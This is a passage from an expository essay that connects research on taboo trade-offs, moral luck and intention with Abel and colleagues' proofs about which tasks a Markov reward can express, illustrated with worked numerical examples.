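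A more sceptical reply is that preferring rising lives is the same kind of error as choosing the longer cold-water trial. But that error came from memory, and people who read about a stranger's life have no memory of it. The sceptic therefore has to say that we judge any long sequence by a few typical or striking moments, whether or not we lived through it. This would explain why five pleasant years seemed to spoil a very happy life, but I find no similar explanation for Velleman's marriages, which have the same low points, endings and average.

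A model that captures a judgement like Velleman's would have to record how happy the couple were each year and which earlier troubles led to their later happiness.

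## Why is it condemned even to consider some trade-offs?

Suppose Ann borrows a book from Ben and spends an evening finding out what a collector would pay for it and wondering whether to sell. She never forms an intention to sell, and she returns the book on the agreed day, just as she would have if the idea had never occurred to her. Ben would probably still trust her less if he knew, although the only difference is what she considered.

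### Taboo, tragic and routine trade-offs

The strongest reactions of this kind concern what psychologists call *taboo trade-offs*. *Taboo Trade-offs* (Fiske and Tetlock, 1997) defines these as explicit comparisons or exchanges that violate deep intuitions about certain relationships and the values that come with them. A father asked how much money his daughter is worth to him will find the question insulting as well as difficult. Comparing apples with oranges is also difficult, but shoppers aren't ashamed to do it.

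*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) distinguishes three kinds of trade-off using *sacred values*, which a community treats as infinitely important and refuses to weigh against ordinary ones. A *routine* trade-off exchanges one ordinary thing for another, such as money for a cleaner's time. A *taboo* trade-off exchanges something sacred for something ordinary, such as a life for money. A *tragic* trade-off is a choice between two sacred things, such as one life and another.

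Cultures and political groups differ in what they hold sacred. Fiske and Tetlock think that people organise their relationships by sharing within a group, by rank, by keeping things even, and by price. A trade-off becomes taboo when someone applies one of these, usually price, to something their culture handles differently. Families share the care of children and democracies give each citizen one vote, so selling a child or a vote causes offence. Tetlock and colleagues asked student members of political organisations about five routine deals, such as buying a house, and nine taboo ones, such as buying votes or paying someone to serve a prison sentence. Average outrage, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 2.68 for the routine deals and 4.48 for the taboo ones. The taboo deals hardly bothered libertarians, while socialists objected even to routine deals more than the other groups did.

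### The administrator who took his time

In another experiment, 228 people read about Robert, who manages health care at a major hospital. Johnny, aged five, needs a liver transplant. In the taboo version, the operation will cost the hospital $1,000,000 that it could spend on better equipment and on salaries to attract good doctors. In the tragic version, there is only one liver and a six-year-old boy needs it just as badly. Robert decides either quickly and easily or with great difficulty after much time and thought, and he either saves Johnny or chooses the alternative.

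Each person read one of the eight resulting stories and rated the decision on several scales, such as wise to foolish and moral to immoral. Tetlock and colleagues combined the ratings into a measure of outrage from 1 to 7:

| What Robert chooses | Quick and easy | Slow and difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Johnny over the money | 1.51 | 3.43 |
| The money over Johnny | 5.14 | 5.71 |
| Johnny over the other boy | 4.43 | 3.05 |
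| The other boy over Johnny | 4.31 | 3.33 |

Most people approved when Robert spent a million dollars to save Johnny, and they reacted most mildly of all when he decided quickly. When he made the same choice slowly, outrage more than doubled. In the tragic version, where he had to choose which of two boys to save, people thought better of him for taking his time, whichever boy he saved. A long deliberation between two children suggests that he takes both lives seriously, whereas a long deliberation over whether to spend money to save a child suggests that he found the choice close.

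People judged considering the trade-off much less harshly than making it. Robert's rating for saving Johnny slowly was 3.43, which is below the middle of the scale and milder than his rating for quickly keeping the money. The slow decision was always a difficult one in the stories, so people may have objected to the time Robert took or to his being torn, and the ratings don't show which.

Tetlock and colleagues also expected that merely thinking about a taboo trade-off would make people feel tainted and respond with *moral cleansing*, meaning acts that reaffirm the threatened value. They asked the readers how willing they would be to help a campaign for organ donation. The average answer was 4.88 out of 7 after the taboo stories and 4.06 after the tragic ones. After the story in which Robert agonised over the money, it was 5.33.

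The experiment with the students had a cleaner comparison. Liberals were more willing to help stop a proposal to legalise the sale of adoption rights if they had already gone through the list of taboo deals (5.68) than if the request came first (4.35), and so were conservatives (5.46 against 4.48). The order made almost no difference among libertarians and Marxists. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge a simpler explanation. The deals and stories may have made people more worried about baby-selling or more aware of the need for organs, so they volunteered because the cause seemed more urgent, whether or not they felt tainted.

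### What a quick decision reveals

Observers may dislike Robert's hesitation because of what they infer from it about his character. Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro (2013), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, found that people thought better of someone who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of someone who hesitated first. They also thought worse of people who did wrong quickly than of people who did wrong after some thought. A quick decision suggests certainty, which makes a good act look better and a bad one look worse. Robert got no credit for hesitating before he kept the money, although the difference between 5.14 and 5.71 was not statistically significant.

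People may also act with such judgements in mind. In *Uncalculating Cooperation Is Used to Signal Trustworthiness* (Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016), one player could help someone at a cost, and a second player then decided how much money to entrust to the first. The researchers measured calculation by whether the first player chose to find out the exact cost before deciding in one experiment, and by how long they thought about the decision in the other. First players calculated less when the second player would learn how they had made the decision. Those who helped without calculating were seen as more trustworthy than calculating helpers, and they did prove more trustworthy.

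This evidence is now weaker. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated one central result from each of 26 papers. The result from Jordan and colleagues was one of the 12 that failed to replicate, despite a larger sample (1,826 against 735). Engeler and Raihani (2024), in *Acting without considering personal costs signals trustworthiness in helpers but not punishers*, ran five experiments with 1,306 pairs of players each. People who helped without checking the cost were again more trustworthy, but the evidence that observers trusted them more was mixed. Among people who paid to punish a cheat, those who ignored the cost were no more trustworthy than those who checked it. So hesitation may well be a sign of how trustworthy a helper is, even if observers with money at stake don't reliably use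 it.

### When it pays not to look

*Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) uses game theory to work out when it makes sense to distrust people who calculate before they cooperate. In one of its examples, you ask a colleague to proofread a paper. If she asks how many pages it has, you may wonder whether she will help when a paper is long.

Their game has two players, whom we can call Ann and Ben. Each round has four steps:

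1. Ann receives a sealed envelope that contains the size of her temptation to let Ben down. It is low with probability *p* and high with probability 1 − *p*.
2. She opens the envelope or leaves it shut.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. Ben, who has seen both choices, ends the relationship or continues. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

If Ann cooperates, she gets *a* and Ben gets *b*. If she defects, she gets more, either *c*(low) or *c*(high) depending on the temptation, and Ben gets a negative amount *d*. Suppose a = b = 1, d = −5, c(low) = 2 and c(high) = 30, with p = 0.8 and w = 0.9. If Ann always cooperates and Ben always continues, her expected total is a/(1 − w) = 10, the same as with a discount factor of 0.9.

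If Ben ends the relationship only when Ann defects, she can look at the temptation without losing him. When the temptation is low, she gives up an immediate 2 to keep a relationship worth at least 10. When it is high, she defects and takes the 30. Ben gets 1 in four rounds out of five and −5 in the other, an average of −0.2, so he would be better off without her.

If Ben instead ends the relationship as soon as Ann looks, then once she has looked she has nothing left to lose by defecting. Her average gain is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 30 = 7.6, which is less than the 10 she gets by cooperating every time without looking. Ben also gets 10. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, so the two strategies form what game theorists call a *Nash equilibrium*. In general, looking matters when

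p·c(low) + (1 − p)·c(high) ≤ a/(1 − w) < c(high)

which here is 7.6 ≤ 10 < 30. If the high temptation were only 9, Ann would cooperate even after looking, and Ben would have no reason to care whether she did. If *w* were 0.85, the relationship would be worth only about 6.7 to her, and she would defect even if Ben punished looking.

People don't need to do this arithmetic. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and cooperating without looking was one of the stable outcomes. They suggest that people came to feel that looking is wrong through a similar process. They predict that taboos will occur where large temptations are rare and betrayal does serious harm, as with selling a child or betraying a country, but acknowledge that nobody has yet shown this. The hospital story fits their explanation poorly, because the million dollars would go to the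 hospital and Robert himself has little to gain.

Their account also requires Ben to notice when Ann looks. He may notice a pause or a question about the price, but often he won't. Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues (2026), in *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules*, model a situation in which observers see what people do but can't be sure why. Some people face a hardship that means they would lose more by helping than others would gain, and other people can pretend to face one. Under a flexible rule, observers excuse anyone who appears to be in difficulty, and under a rigid one they excuse nobody. The rigid rule is wasteful because it demands help even during hardship, when, in one illustration, the helper loses 2 and others gain only 0.75. But it can sustain cooperation among impatient people with easy excuses, where cooperation would collapse under the flexible rule. This may be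 why people say "always keep your promises" even when they can think of good reasons for exceptions.

### Is considering it wrong in itself?

Hoffman and colleagues think the evening Ann spent calculating matters as evidence of what she may do later. On their account, Ben would have no reason to mind if he could be certain that she would never sell anything of his. Some philosophers think he might still have a reason to mind.

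Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that some options are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equal in value. He also thought that refusing to compare certain things can be part of having certain relationships. Fiske and Tetlock summarized this idea as "to compare is to destroy". On this view, a man who turns down money to leave his wife is refusing to compare her company with money, rather than judging that it is worth more than the sum offered. If he had been open to finding the right price, his marriage would already have been a different kind of relationship.

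Bernard Williams made a related point in *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976). He imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife and because morality permits saving one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". No money is involved, and he makes the right choice for a respectable reason, but his wife might have hoped that her being his wife would be reason enough.

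A consequentialist can accept much of this. Peter Railton argued in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) that people who want to do the most good should often develop attachments that keep them from calculating, because lives with such attachments tend to go better. On this view, refusing to consider something is valuable because of what the habit produces. The difference from Raz's view is clearer in a brief lapse. Suppose a husband wonders for a minute what offer he would accept to leave his marriage, dismisses the idea and never thinks of it again. If the habit survives, Railton need not object to the lapse. It also seems too harsh to say that the lapse changed the marriage, since people can't choose everything that occurs to them. Raz's point is more plausible about a husband who takes an offer seriously, for example by asking for a higher one.

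### What a refusal to compare can hide

Sacred values are less absolute than people say. Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner found in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000) that people who claimed they would never trade off a value were often willing to do so when the probability and amount of harm were small. Taking infinite importance literally also has an absurd consequence: if a life were worth infinitely more than money, a one-in-a-million chance of saving it would be worth any sum, because a millionth of infinity is still infinite. In practice, parents accept a small risk to their children's lives when they drive them to see a film.

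Tetlock (2003) also reports, in *Thinking the unthinkable*, that people outraged by a taboo trade-off often accept it when someone redescribes it as routine or tragic. Robert's choice is easy to redescribe as tragic if the million dollars would buy equipment that saves several other patients, because he is then choosing between lives. In a hospital with a fixed budget, this is often the more accurate description, even if some would call it a rhetorical trick.

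Refusing to compare lives with money may lead to deaths, though nobody can say whose. Fiske and Tetlock describe how officials who can't avoid such choices escape blame by obscuring them, delaying them or passing them to someone else. They suspect that explaining the trade-off openly is the least effective way to escape blame. Hoffman and colleagues add that policies based on taboos, such as bans on euthanasia, can be bad for society, because their supporters gain trust while everyone bears the harm. Unlike a father, who never needs to consider offers for his daughter, someone who sets a hospital's budget has to compare lives with money.

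### Thoughts as part of the history

Suppose two administrators both save Johnny on the same day, but only one considered keeping the money. As with the missed birthday call, the outward events are the same, so their rewards can differ only if the history includes steps such as "considers keeping the money".

Once it does, a Markov reward can express a simple dislike of considering the money, by attaching a penalty to that step. The judgements about quick and slow decisions are harder to express. Suppose that someone finds a wallet and either decides at once, with a reward of *x*, or deliberates, with a reward of *y*. The finder then returns the wallet or keeps it, and the state doesn't record whether he deliberated. To match the judgements that Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro found, the rewards must satisfy:

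- if he returns it: x + γ·r(return) > y + γ·r(return), so x > y
- if he keeps it: y + γ·r(keep) > x + γ·r(keep), so y > x

As with the borrowed book, no numbers satisfy both lines unless the state records the earlier step, which here is the deliberation.

But whoever assigns the reward may see only a delay, which could have other causes, such as waiting for a test result. Rewarding prompt decisions also gives people a reason to calculate quickly or in private. If Ann could open her envelopes without Ben noticing, she would cooperate when the temptation was low and take the 30 when it was high. With the numbers above, she could expect about 24 in total instead of 10, and Ben could expect about −0.7.

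## Is an act judged by its intention or by its result?

People can be outraged at an administrator merely for considering a choice that he never makes. They also care about results, even when luck decides them. Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, describes two men, Hal and Peter, who drink beer at a bar and lose control of their cars while driving home on icy roads. Hal hits a neighbour's tree and can expect a $250 fine in Massachusetts. Peter hits and kills a girl playing in the snow and faces between two and a half and fifteen years in prison. It seems unfair to treat them so differently when they took the same risk, but it also seems wrong to fine Peter only $250 or to send Hal to prison.

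### Moral luck

Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams drew philosophers' attention to such cases in the 1970s, under the name *moral luck*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) explains, the cases conflict with the *control principle*, that we can judge people only for what depends on factors under their control. Most people accept the principle in simple cases. If a woman steps on your toes because someone pushed her, you stop blaming her once you find out. But we also blame a gunman who kills his target more than one who misses because his target trips, even though neither controlled whether the target tripped.

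One reply is that luck affects only our evidence of how blameworthy someone is. We rarely know how determined a person was, and a successful murder is some sign that the killer had a serious plan. If we knew that two gunmen had the same plan and resolve, we would judge them alike. This reply works less well for the drivers, although someone could suspect that Peter was drunker than Hal or driving faster.

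Another reply is that a bad result can affect how we should treat someone without making the act more wrong. Henning Jensen argued in 1984 that everyone takes some risks, so blaming every risk-taker as severely as Peter would demand more care than people can manage. Williams imagined a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel a regret that no bystander feels, and may want to make amends. Someone who denies moral luck can also say that we expect him to feel this way and mistake that expectation for a judgement that he is more to blame. Critics answer that if Peter ought to blame himself more than Hal blames himself, it is hard to see why other people shouldn't blame Peter more too.

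Michael Zimmerman separates the *scope* of responsibility from its *degree*. Peter is responsible for more things than Hal, including a death, but he is not responsible to a higher degree. Zimmerman extended this to luck in people's circumstances. Suppose George kills Henry for insulting him, while Georg would have killed Henrik for the same insults but is deaf and never hears them. Zimmerman holds that Georg is as responsible as George, even though there is nothing he is responsible for. Many people will find this hard to accept, but Nagel had already seen why it is difficult to discount only luck in results. Luck also determines which situations we face and what sort of people we are, so we would need a reason to count these kinds of luck but not luck in results.

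### Wrongness, blame and punishment

Cushman tested whether ordinary people judge how wrong an act is differently from how much punishment it deserves. In one story, Jenny is welding metal with a partner in a sculpture class. She either wants to burn her partner's hand or doesn't, and she either thinks the heat will burn it or doesn't. The partner either gets burned or happens to let go in time. This story and seven others each had eight versions. For each question, 160 people read one version of every story and answered on a scale from 1 to 7. The table shows how much of the variation in average ratings within each story came from each factor.

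| Question | What the agent believed | What the agent wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was it? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Was it permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The result's share was about seven times as large for blame and punishment as for wrongness, but belief had the largest share for all four questions. Cushman thinks it makes sense that belief counts for more than desire. It is wrong to serve a guest a cake you believe is poisonous, even if you have no wish to hurt anyone. Hoping the cake is poisonous, without believing it is, is not wrong in the same way.

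In another experiment, the partner let go of Jenny's piece of metal but was then burned by a different piece. People blamed Jenny less than when nobody got hurt, although her intention was the same. Their judgements of wrongness fell only slightly. Cushman explained this by two competing processes. In one, people start from a harm and look for whoever caused it. In the other, they start from an action and consider the agent's state of mind. When a different piece of metal causes the burn, the first process leads people to clear Jenny. When there is no burn, they have no harm to trace, so they judge her by her bad intention.

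*The neural basis of the interaction between theory of mind and moral judgment* (Young, Cushman and colleagues, 2007) compared failed attempts with accidents. In one story, Grace gives a friend some powder. People condemned her when she thought it was poison but it was sugar, and mostly excused her when she thought it was sugar but it was poison and her friend died. The right temporoparietal junction, a brain region involved in thinking about other people's beliefs, responded most strongly to the failed attempts. This suggests that people were considering Grace's beliefs, but it doesn't show how much those beliefs ought to count.

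Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) found that, as children grow up, intent begins to affect how naughty they think someone is before it affects how much punishment they think the person deserves.

### Does everyone care about intentions?

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports interviews with 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or gardeners; the other two were Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, a rural community in Ukraine. The interviews used stories in which a man hit someone, poisoned a village well, took another person's bag or broke a food taboo. Some versions described the act as deliberate or gave him a motive, while others described an accident or gave him a reason not to do it.

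The odds of a rating one point harsher on a five-point scale were five times as high for deliberate or motivated acts as for others. This ratio was 20 for theft, 7 for poisoning and only 1.5 for the food taboo. The effect was largest in the two Western societies. Intention made no significant difference overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Yasawa islands of Fiji. But people in every society, including Yasawa, largely excused someone who hit another person in self-defence or to reach a bucket and put out a fire.

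With about 30 people from each society, the differences between particular societies are less certain than the overall pattern. Some Pacific societies also discourage speculation about other people's reasons, so people in Yasawa may have cared about intentions but been reluctant to guess at them. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* (2021) points out that people everywhere judge by outward actions and results in some contexts. Drivers in Los Angeles, for example, get speeding tickets whether or not they meant to speed.

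### Seeing both cases

Cushman's participants never saw the same story with two different endings. In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), Kneer and Machery tested whether this matters, using a story about a mother who leaves her two-year-old son beside a full bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In one version, Anna returns to find her son drowned, and in the other, Beth finds hers where she left him. In one study, 196 people each read about only one of the mothers, and in another, 95 people read about and rated both.

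| Judgement | Effect of the drowning when people read one story (in standard deviations) | People who rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 64% |

Most people treated the mothers alike once they could compare them, though a substantial minority still wanted to punish Anna more. The pattern was similar for a toymaker who fails to test his paint for lead, where 89 percent rated him equally wrong whether or not children died, but only 55 percent gave the same rating for punishment. Outside experiments we usually see only what happened, so everyday judgements probably resemble those of people who read one story.

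Kneer and Machery also asked 566 people who had read only one story about the mother's beliefs and the danger. They rated what she knew or believed the same for Anna and Beth. But those who read about Anna put the probability of an accident at 59 percent on average, compared with 47 percent among those who read about Beth, and agreed more strongly that the mother should have realised how high it was. Perceived negligence accounted for part of the difference in wrongness ratings. In the toymaker story, perceived probability and negligence were enough to explain the differences in ratings of wrongness and blame, but not in punishment.

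Later studies support this. *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias* (Kneer and Skoczen, 2022) again found, in ten experiments with 2,043 people, that harmful results made harm seem more probable and the agent more negligent. Nobes et al. (2023) found that people generally assigned severe punishment for an accident only if the agent seemed negligent and the result was bad. Young (2010) instead explains the effect by the unlucky agent's false belief, such as that a child will be safe, which people consider less justified. *Mental States*, a review by Kupfer et al. (2026), also discusses how people infer bad states of mind from bad results.

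These results support the philosophers who say that luck affects only our evidence, and those who say that it affects only punishment. The results don't settle whether moral luck exists, because the majority could be wrong. People who rate two nearly identical stories one after the other may also be trying to look consistent.

### The risk and the result

Suppose Ann has left Ben's book on a garden table, and the chance of rain overnight is 0.1. Rain would ruin the book, and fetching it would mean a walk in the cold. Avoiding the walk is worth 2 and a ruined book is worth −50. Leaving the book out has an expected value of 2 − 0.1 × 50 = −3, and fetching it has a value of 0, so Ann ought to fetch it. But if she leaves it out and the night is dry, the return is 2, which is better than the 0 from fetching it. If we judged her choice by its result, we would therefore approve of the worse policy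 nine times out of ten.

We could instead penalise the risk, by subtracting 5 every time Ann leaves the book out, whatever the weather:

| What Ann does | Return if it rains | Return if it is dry | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetches the book | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves it, with a penalty of 50 for a ruined book | −48 | 2 | −3 |
| Leaves it, with a penalty of 5 for the risk | −3 | −3 | −3 |

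Each policy has the same expected return under both penalties, so an agent that maximises expected return should behave the same way under either. In general, we can replace a Markov reward that depends on the next state with its average over the possible next states without changing any policy's expected return. Two people can therefore agree on what Ann should do and still disagree about moral luck. Their disagreement appears only when they rank the histories, which are equal under the control principle but not under a penalty for ruined books.

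In the example, the chance of rain is known, so we learn nothing more from the weather about how careless Ann was. When the chance is uncertain, a bad result is some evidence that the risk was high. Suppose it rains in Ann's garden on either 5 or 15 percent of such nights, and the two rates are equally likely. The best estimate is 10 percent before the night, 12.5 percent after rain, and about 9.7 percent after a dry night. It is therefore reasonable to raise our estimate of the risk somewhat after rain, but the higher estimate doesn't show that Ann was careless, since she had to decide before the rain. Kneer and Machery note that negligence in law and ethics is usually defined by how probable the harm was at the time of the action.

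### Does punishing bad results teach people?

In *The Adaptive Logic of Moral Luck* (2016), Justin Martin and Fiery Cushman suggest that people punish accidents because punishment teaches others to be more careful. If Ben scolds Ann for a ruined book, she has reason to bring books in next time, even if she meant no harm. He also can't see her intentions, and if he excused everyone who claimed to have meant well, people could harm others on purpose and escape punishment.

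Cushman, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2009) studied such punishment in *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a "Trembling Hand" Game*. One player divided $10 with another by rolling one of three dice. One die usually gave a selfish split, one a fair split and one a generous split, but any die could give any of the three. The second player saw the choice of die and the result, and could then add to or subtract from the first player's money. The result substantially influenced these responses, even though the choice of die showed what the first player had wanted. In *To Punish or to Leave* (2015), Martin and Cushman let some players reward or punish their partners and let others decide whether to keep them. Punishment depended more on results, while decisions about keeping a partner depended more on intentions. This fits the teaching account, because punishment can change what someone does,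 while intentions help predict what a partner will do next.

One difficulty is that people learn slowly from results when harm is rare. If Ann leaves books out on ten nights, the chance that none of them gets wet is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, and she may conclude that the habit is safe. She would learn on the first night if she were penalized for the risk, but someone would have to notice that the book was outside. Failed attempts are also a problem for the account. A gunman who misses needs to learn not to shoot people as much as one who hits, so a teacher would have little reason to punish him less. Severe punishment for accidents may also teach people to avoid useful activities, such as lending and borrowing books, as well as careless ones.

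These objections weaken the account as a justification for sending Peter to prison and letting Hal off with a fine. They don't refute it as an explanation of why people came to punish results, because a habit can be useful on the whole and still go wrong in many cases, and people can follow it without having teaching in mind.

### What the agent aimed at

Ann might leave the book out to avoid the walk, or because she resents Ben and hopes it will rain. Her policy is the same in both cases, and so is the history, at least the part a camera in the garden would record. Most people would judge her differently in the two cases, so their judgment depends on her motive as well as on the risk and the result.

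Philosophers often say that an agent intentionally brings about an outcome if she both wants and foresees it. Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018), give a more exact test for what someone intends. They start from the probabilities that the agent assigns to the ways things might go and the utility that she attaches to each outcome. Take an act *a* that she prefers to the alternatives, and a set *O* of features of the outcome. She intends to affect *O* if

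EU(a) ≤ the highest EU(a′) when *O* turns out as it would under *a*

and no smaller part of *O* would satisfy the same condition. Here EU is expected utility and a′ is any alternative to *a*. If an alternative becomes just as good once *O* is guaranteed to turn out the same way, then *O* was her reason for choosing *a*. She intends a particular result, such as a ruined book, if she also thinks it possible and likes it at least as much as any other result that she thinks possible.

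Suppose the lazy Ann values avoiding the walk at 2 and a ruined book at −10, because she would have to apologise. Leaving the book out, with a 0.1 chance of ruin, is worth 2 − 0.1 × 10 = 1 to her, and fetching it is worth 0. If she could avoid the cold and still have the book brought in, that would be worth 2, so comfort was her reason. If fetching the book didn't change its chance of ruin, fetching it would be worth −1 and she would still leave it out. She therefore doesn't intend to affect the book.

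The resentful Ann doesn't mind the walk and values a ruined book at 30. Leaving it out is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3 to her. If fetching the book made no difference to whether it was ruined, fetching it would also be worth 3, so she would have no reason to prefer leaving it. She intends to ruin the book whether or not it rains, although she thinks she will probably fail.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness separately. It depends on how much more likely the act makes the harm than an alternative would, and it is lower if the alternative is burdensome. Both versions of Ann raise the chance of a ruined book by 0.1, and neither becomes more blameworthy when it rains. Whether Ann actually ruined the book depends instead on what caused what in the history that occurred.

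Such a definition is hard to use because it requires the agent's own probabilities and utilities. Ben can see a wet book, and perhaps a weather forecast, but he has to guess at the rest, as he would with the missed birthday call.

Even a record of Ann's reasons may not be enough to tell whether she acted intentionally. Suppose the night is dry, and in the morning the resentful Ann goes out to check on the book, trips and knocks it into a pond. She intended to ruin the book and she caused its ruin, but she did not ruin it intentionally, because the accident was not part of her plan. *Deconstructing intent to reconstruct morality* (Cushman, 2015) describes intentional action as a chain of causes that runs from mental states through actions to results. A reward that depended on whether Ann acted intentionally would therefore need a record of how her mental states, actions and their results were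 causally connected.

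## Which tasks can no Markov reward express?

If the state records only where the book is, no Markov reward can express the ordinary judgement about Ann and Ben. The same is true of some tasks that have nothing to do with morality, including some that an agent can carry out perfectly without memory.

### Alice's task and Bob's reward

Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who has a task in mind for a learning agent, Bob. Bob only maximises reward, so Alice has to translate her task into rewards. Abel and colleagues define tasks separately from rewards so that they can ask whether the translation succeeds. Researchers often treat the reward as the definition of the task, which leaves nothing to translate.

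"On the Expressivity of Markov Reward" considers three ways for Alice to state a task. She can name a *set of acceptable policies*. A reward expresses this task if all the acceptable policies tie for the highest expected return from the starting state and every other policy gets less. She can give an *ordering of policies*, from great to terrible, perhaps leaving some uncompared. Or she can give an *ordering of histories* of some fixed length, such as "safely reach the goal within thirty steps, or at least get halfway within twenty".

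Naming only the best policy often leaves out things Alice cares about. Suppose Bob is a robot in a room with a goal in one corner and a fire in another. "Reach the goal quickly" doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still, though Alice presumably thinks it is.

The policies here are all deterministic and state-based, so each assigns one action to each state. Abel and colleagues proved that, for each of the three kinds of task, there are environment–task pairs for which no Markov reward expresses the task. The theorem doesn't imply that every environment has such a task. With one state and two actions, for example, Alice can accept one action, the other or both, and a suitable reward exists in each case. Abel and Ho informally restate the theorem as holding for any finite environment, which is too strong.

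### A varied diet

Suppose Ann spends alternate days at home and at the office, whatever she does, and has either fish or meat for lunch. Her doctor wants her to eat fish in one place and meat in the other, and doesn't mind which goes where. The state records only where she is. Write V(fish, meat) for the return from eating fish at home and meat at the office, starting at home. Home days have weights 1, γ², γ⁴ and so on, and office days have weights γ, γ³, γ⁵ and so on, so

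V(x, y) = [r(home, x) + γ·r(office, y)] / (1 − γ²)

Adding up the two varied diets gives the same total as adding up the two monotonous ones:

V(fish, meat) + V(meat, fish) = V(fish, fish) + V(meat, meat)

The two sides are equal because each contains each of the four rewards exactly once, with the same weight. Suppose both varied diets are optimal, with a return of *v*. The left side is then 2*v*, and neither diet on the right can return more than *v*, so each must return exactly *v*. Any reward that makes both varied diets optimal therefore also makes both fish every day and meat every day optimal.

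Nor does it help to let the varied diets differ in value, as long as both beat the monotonous ones. The left side would then be larger than the right. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 for fish at home and for meat at the office, and 0 otherwise, gives these returns:

| Home | Office | Return | Doctor's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| fish | meat | 10 | good |
| fish | fish | 5.26 | bad |
| meat | meat | 4.74 | bad |
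| meat | fish | 0 | good |

One of the good diets comes first and the other comes last.

Abel and colleagues prove their theorem with this structure, which has two states and two actions. They compare it to XOR ("exclusive or"), the logical operation that is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The borrowed book has the same structure, since the acceptable pairs are handing the book over if there was a promise and keeping it if it was a gift.

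The task stays inexpressible even if Alice can choose the discount factor, or how Ann's actions affect where she goes next. If one varied diet is worth less than the other, it isn't optimal, so changing the lunch in just one place can make it at least as good. That change produces a monotonous diet, which is then no worse than a diet the doctor approves of.

Ann can eat well without memory by following a state-based policy, "fish at home, meat at the office". But judging her lunch requires memory, because whether fish is a good choice today depends on what she had yesterday, which the state doesn't include.

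### Always moving the same way

In another of Abel and colleagues' examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whether left, right, up or down. The state is the robot's position. If a reward makes all four policies optimal from every cell, then each direction is an optimal move in every cell, so a robot that keeps changing direction does just as well.

Position can sometimes stand in for memory. If the robot always starts in the middle, Alice can reward it only for moving outwards along the middle row and column. Only a robot that keeps going straight then collects every reward, because its position shows which way it set off. This no longer works if the robot may start anywhere, because the same cell can lie on a path going up or on a path going right. Even with a fixed start, "always right" earns the same reward as a policy that differs only in cells the robot never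 visits, so the task remains inexpressible under Abel and colleagues' definition. This second kind of failure seems harmless, since the two policies would never behave differently.

### Testing whether a reward exists

Abel and colleagues also found an efficient way to tell whether a given task is expressible. It uses the fact that a policy's expected return is a sum over states and actions:

V = Σ ρ(s, a)·r(s, a)

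Here ρ(s, a) is how often the policy takes action *a* in state *s*, with later visits discounted. For Ann's fish-and-meat diet, ρ is 5.26 for fish at home and 4.74 for meat at the office. Once we know the environment, these visit counts are fixed, and only the rewards are unknown.

For a set of acceptable policies, the test then goes as follows:

1. Compute the visit counts of each acceptable policy, and of each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state.
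2. Require all the acceptable policies to have the same return.
3. Require each of the others to fall short of that return by at least some gap ε.
4. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible.

The last step is a *linear program*, which computers can solve efficiently. If the largest possible gap is above zero, the rewards found express the task. Otherwise, no Markov reward does. In Ann's case, each monotonous diet would have to fall short of *v* by at least ε, so together they would be worth at most 2v − 2ε. But they are worth exactly 2v, so ε can't be positive.

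The third step leaves out most of the unacceptable policies. With ten states and four actions there are more than a million deterministic policies, but only 30 of them differ from a given policy in one state. Comparing with these neighbours is enough because improving an unacceptable policy one state at a time eventually makes it optimal. At some point it must become acceptable, and the last unacceptable policy before that change is one of the neighbours. Every acceptable policy is better than that neighbour, which is at least as good as the starting policy.

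Similar programs work for orderings of policies and of histories, but they require a complete model of the environment and rewards that can take any value. If Alice may use only the rewards 0 and 1, finding rewards that match an ordering of policies becomes *NP-hard*, so no known method is fast in every case.

### How many tasks fail?

Abel and colleagues used the test to estimate how common inexpressible tasks are. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, a discount factor of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and each task was usually a set of two acceptable policies. They varied one feature of the environment or the task at a time and drew 200 random tasks for each setting. In nearly every setting, some tasks were inexpressible. More tasks were expressible when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others and did not have to tie with each other.

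The share of expressible tasks fell as Alice accepted more policies, and most sharply as the acceptable policies became less alike. The diet example suggests why. If two policies are both optimal, so is every policy that follows one in some states and the other elsewhere, at least when all the policies visit every state. If the two differ in three states, this makes eight optimal policies, including the original two. In an environment of this size, each policy can be paired with 80 others, only 8 of which differ from it in a single state. By this reasoning, for about nine in ten randomly chosen pairs, no reward makes exactly those two policies optimal.

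Random tasks may not resemble the tasks people want done, which probably have more structure. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends may depend on the environments they chose. The experiment does show, however, that inexpressible tasks are not rare.

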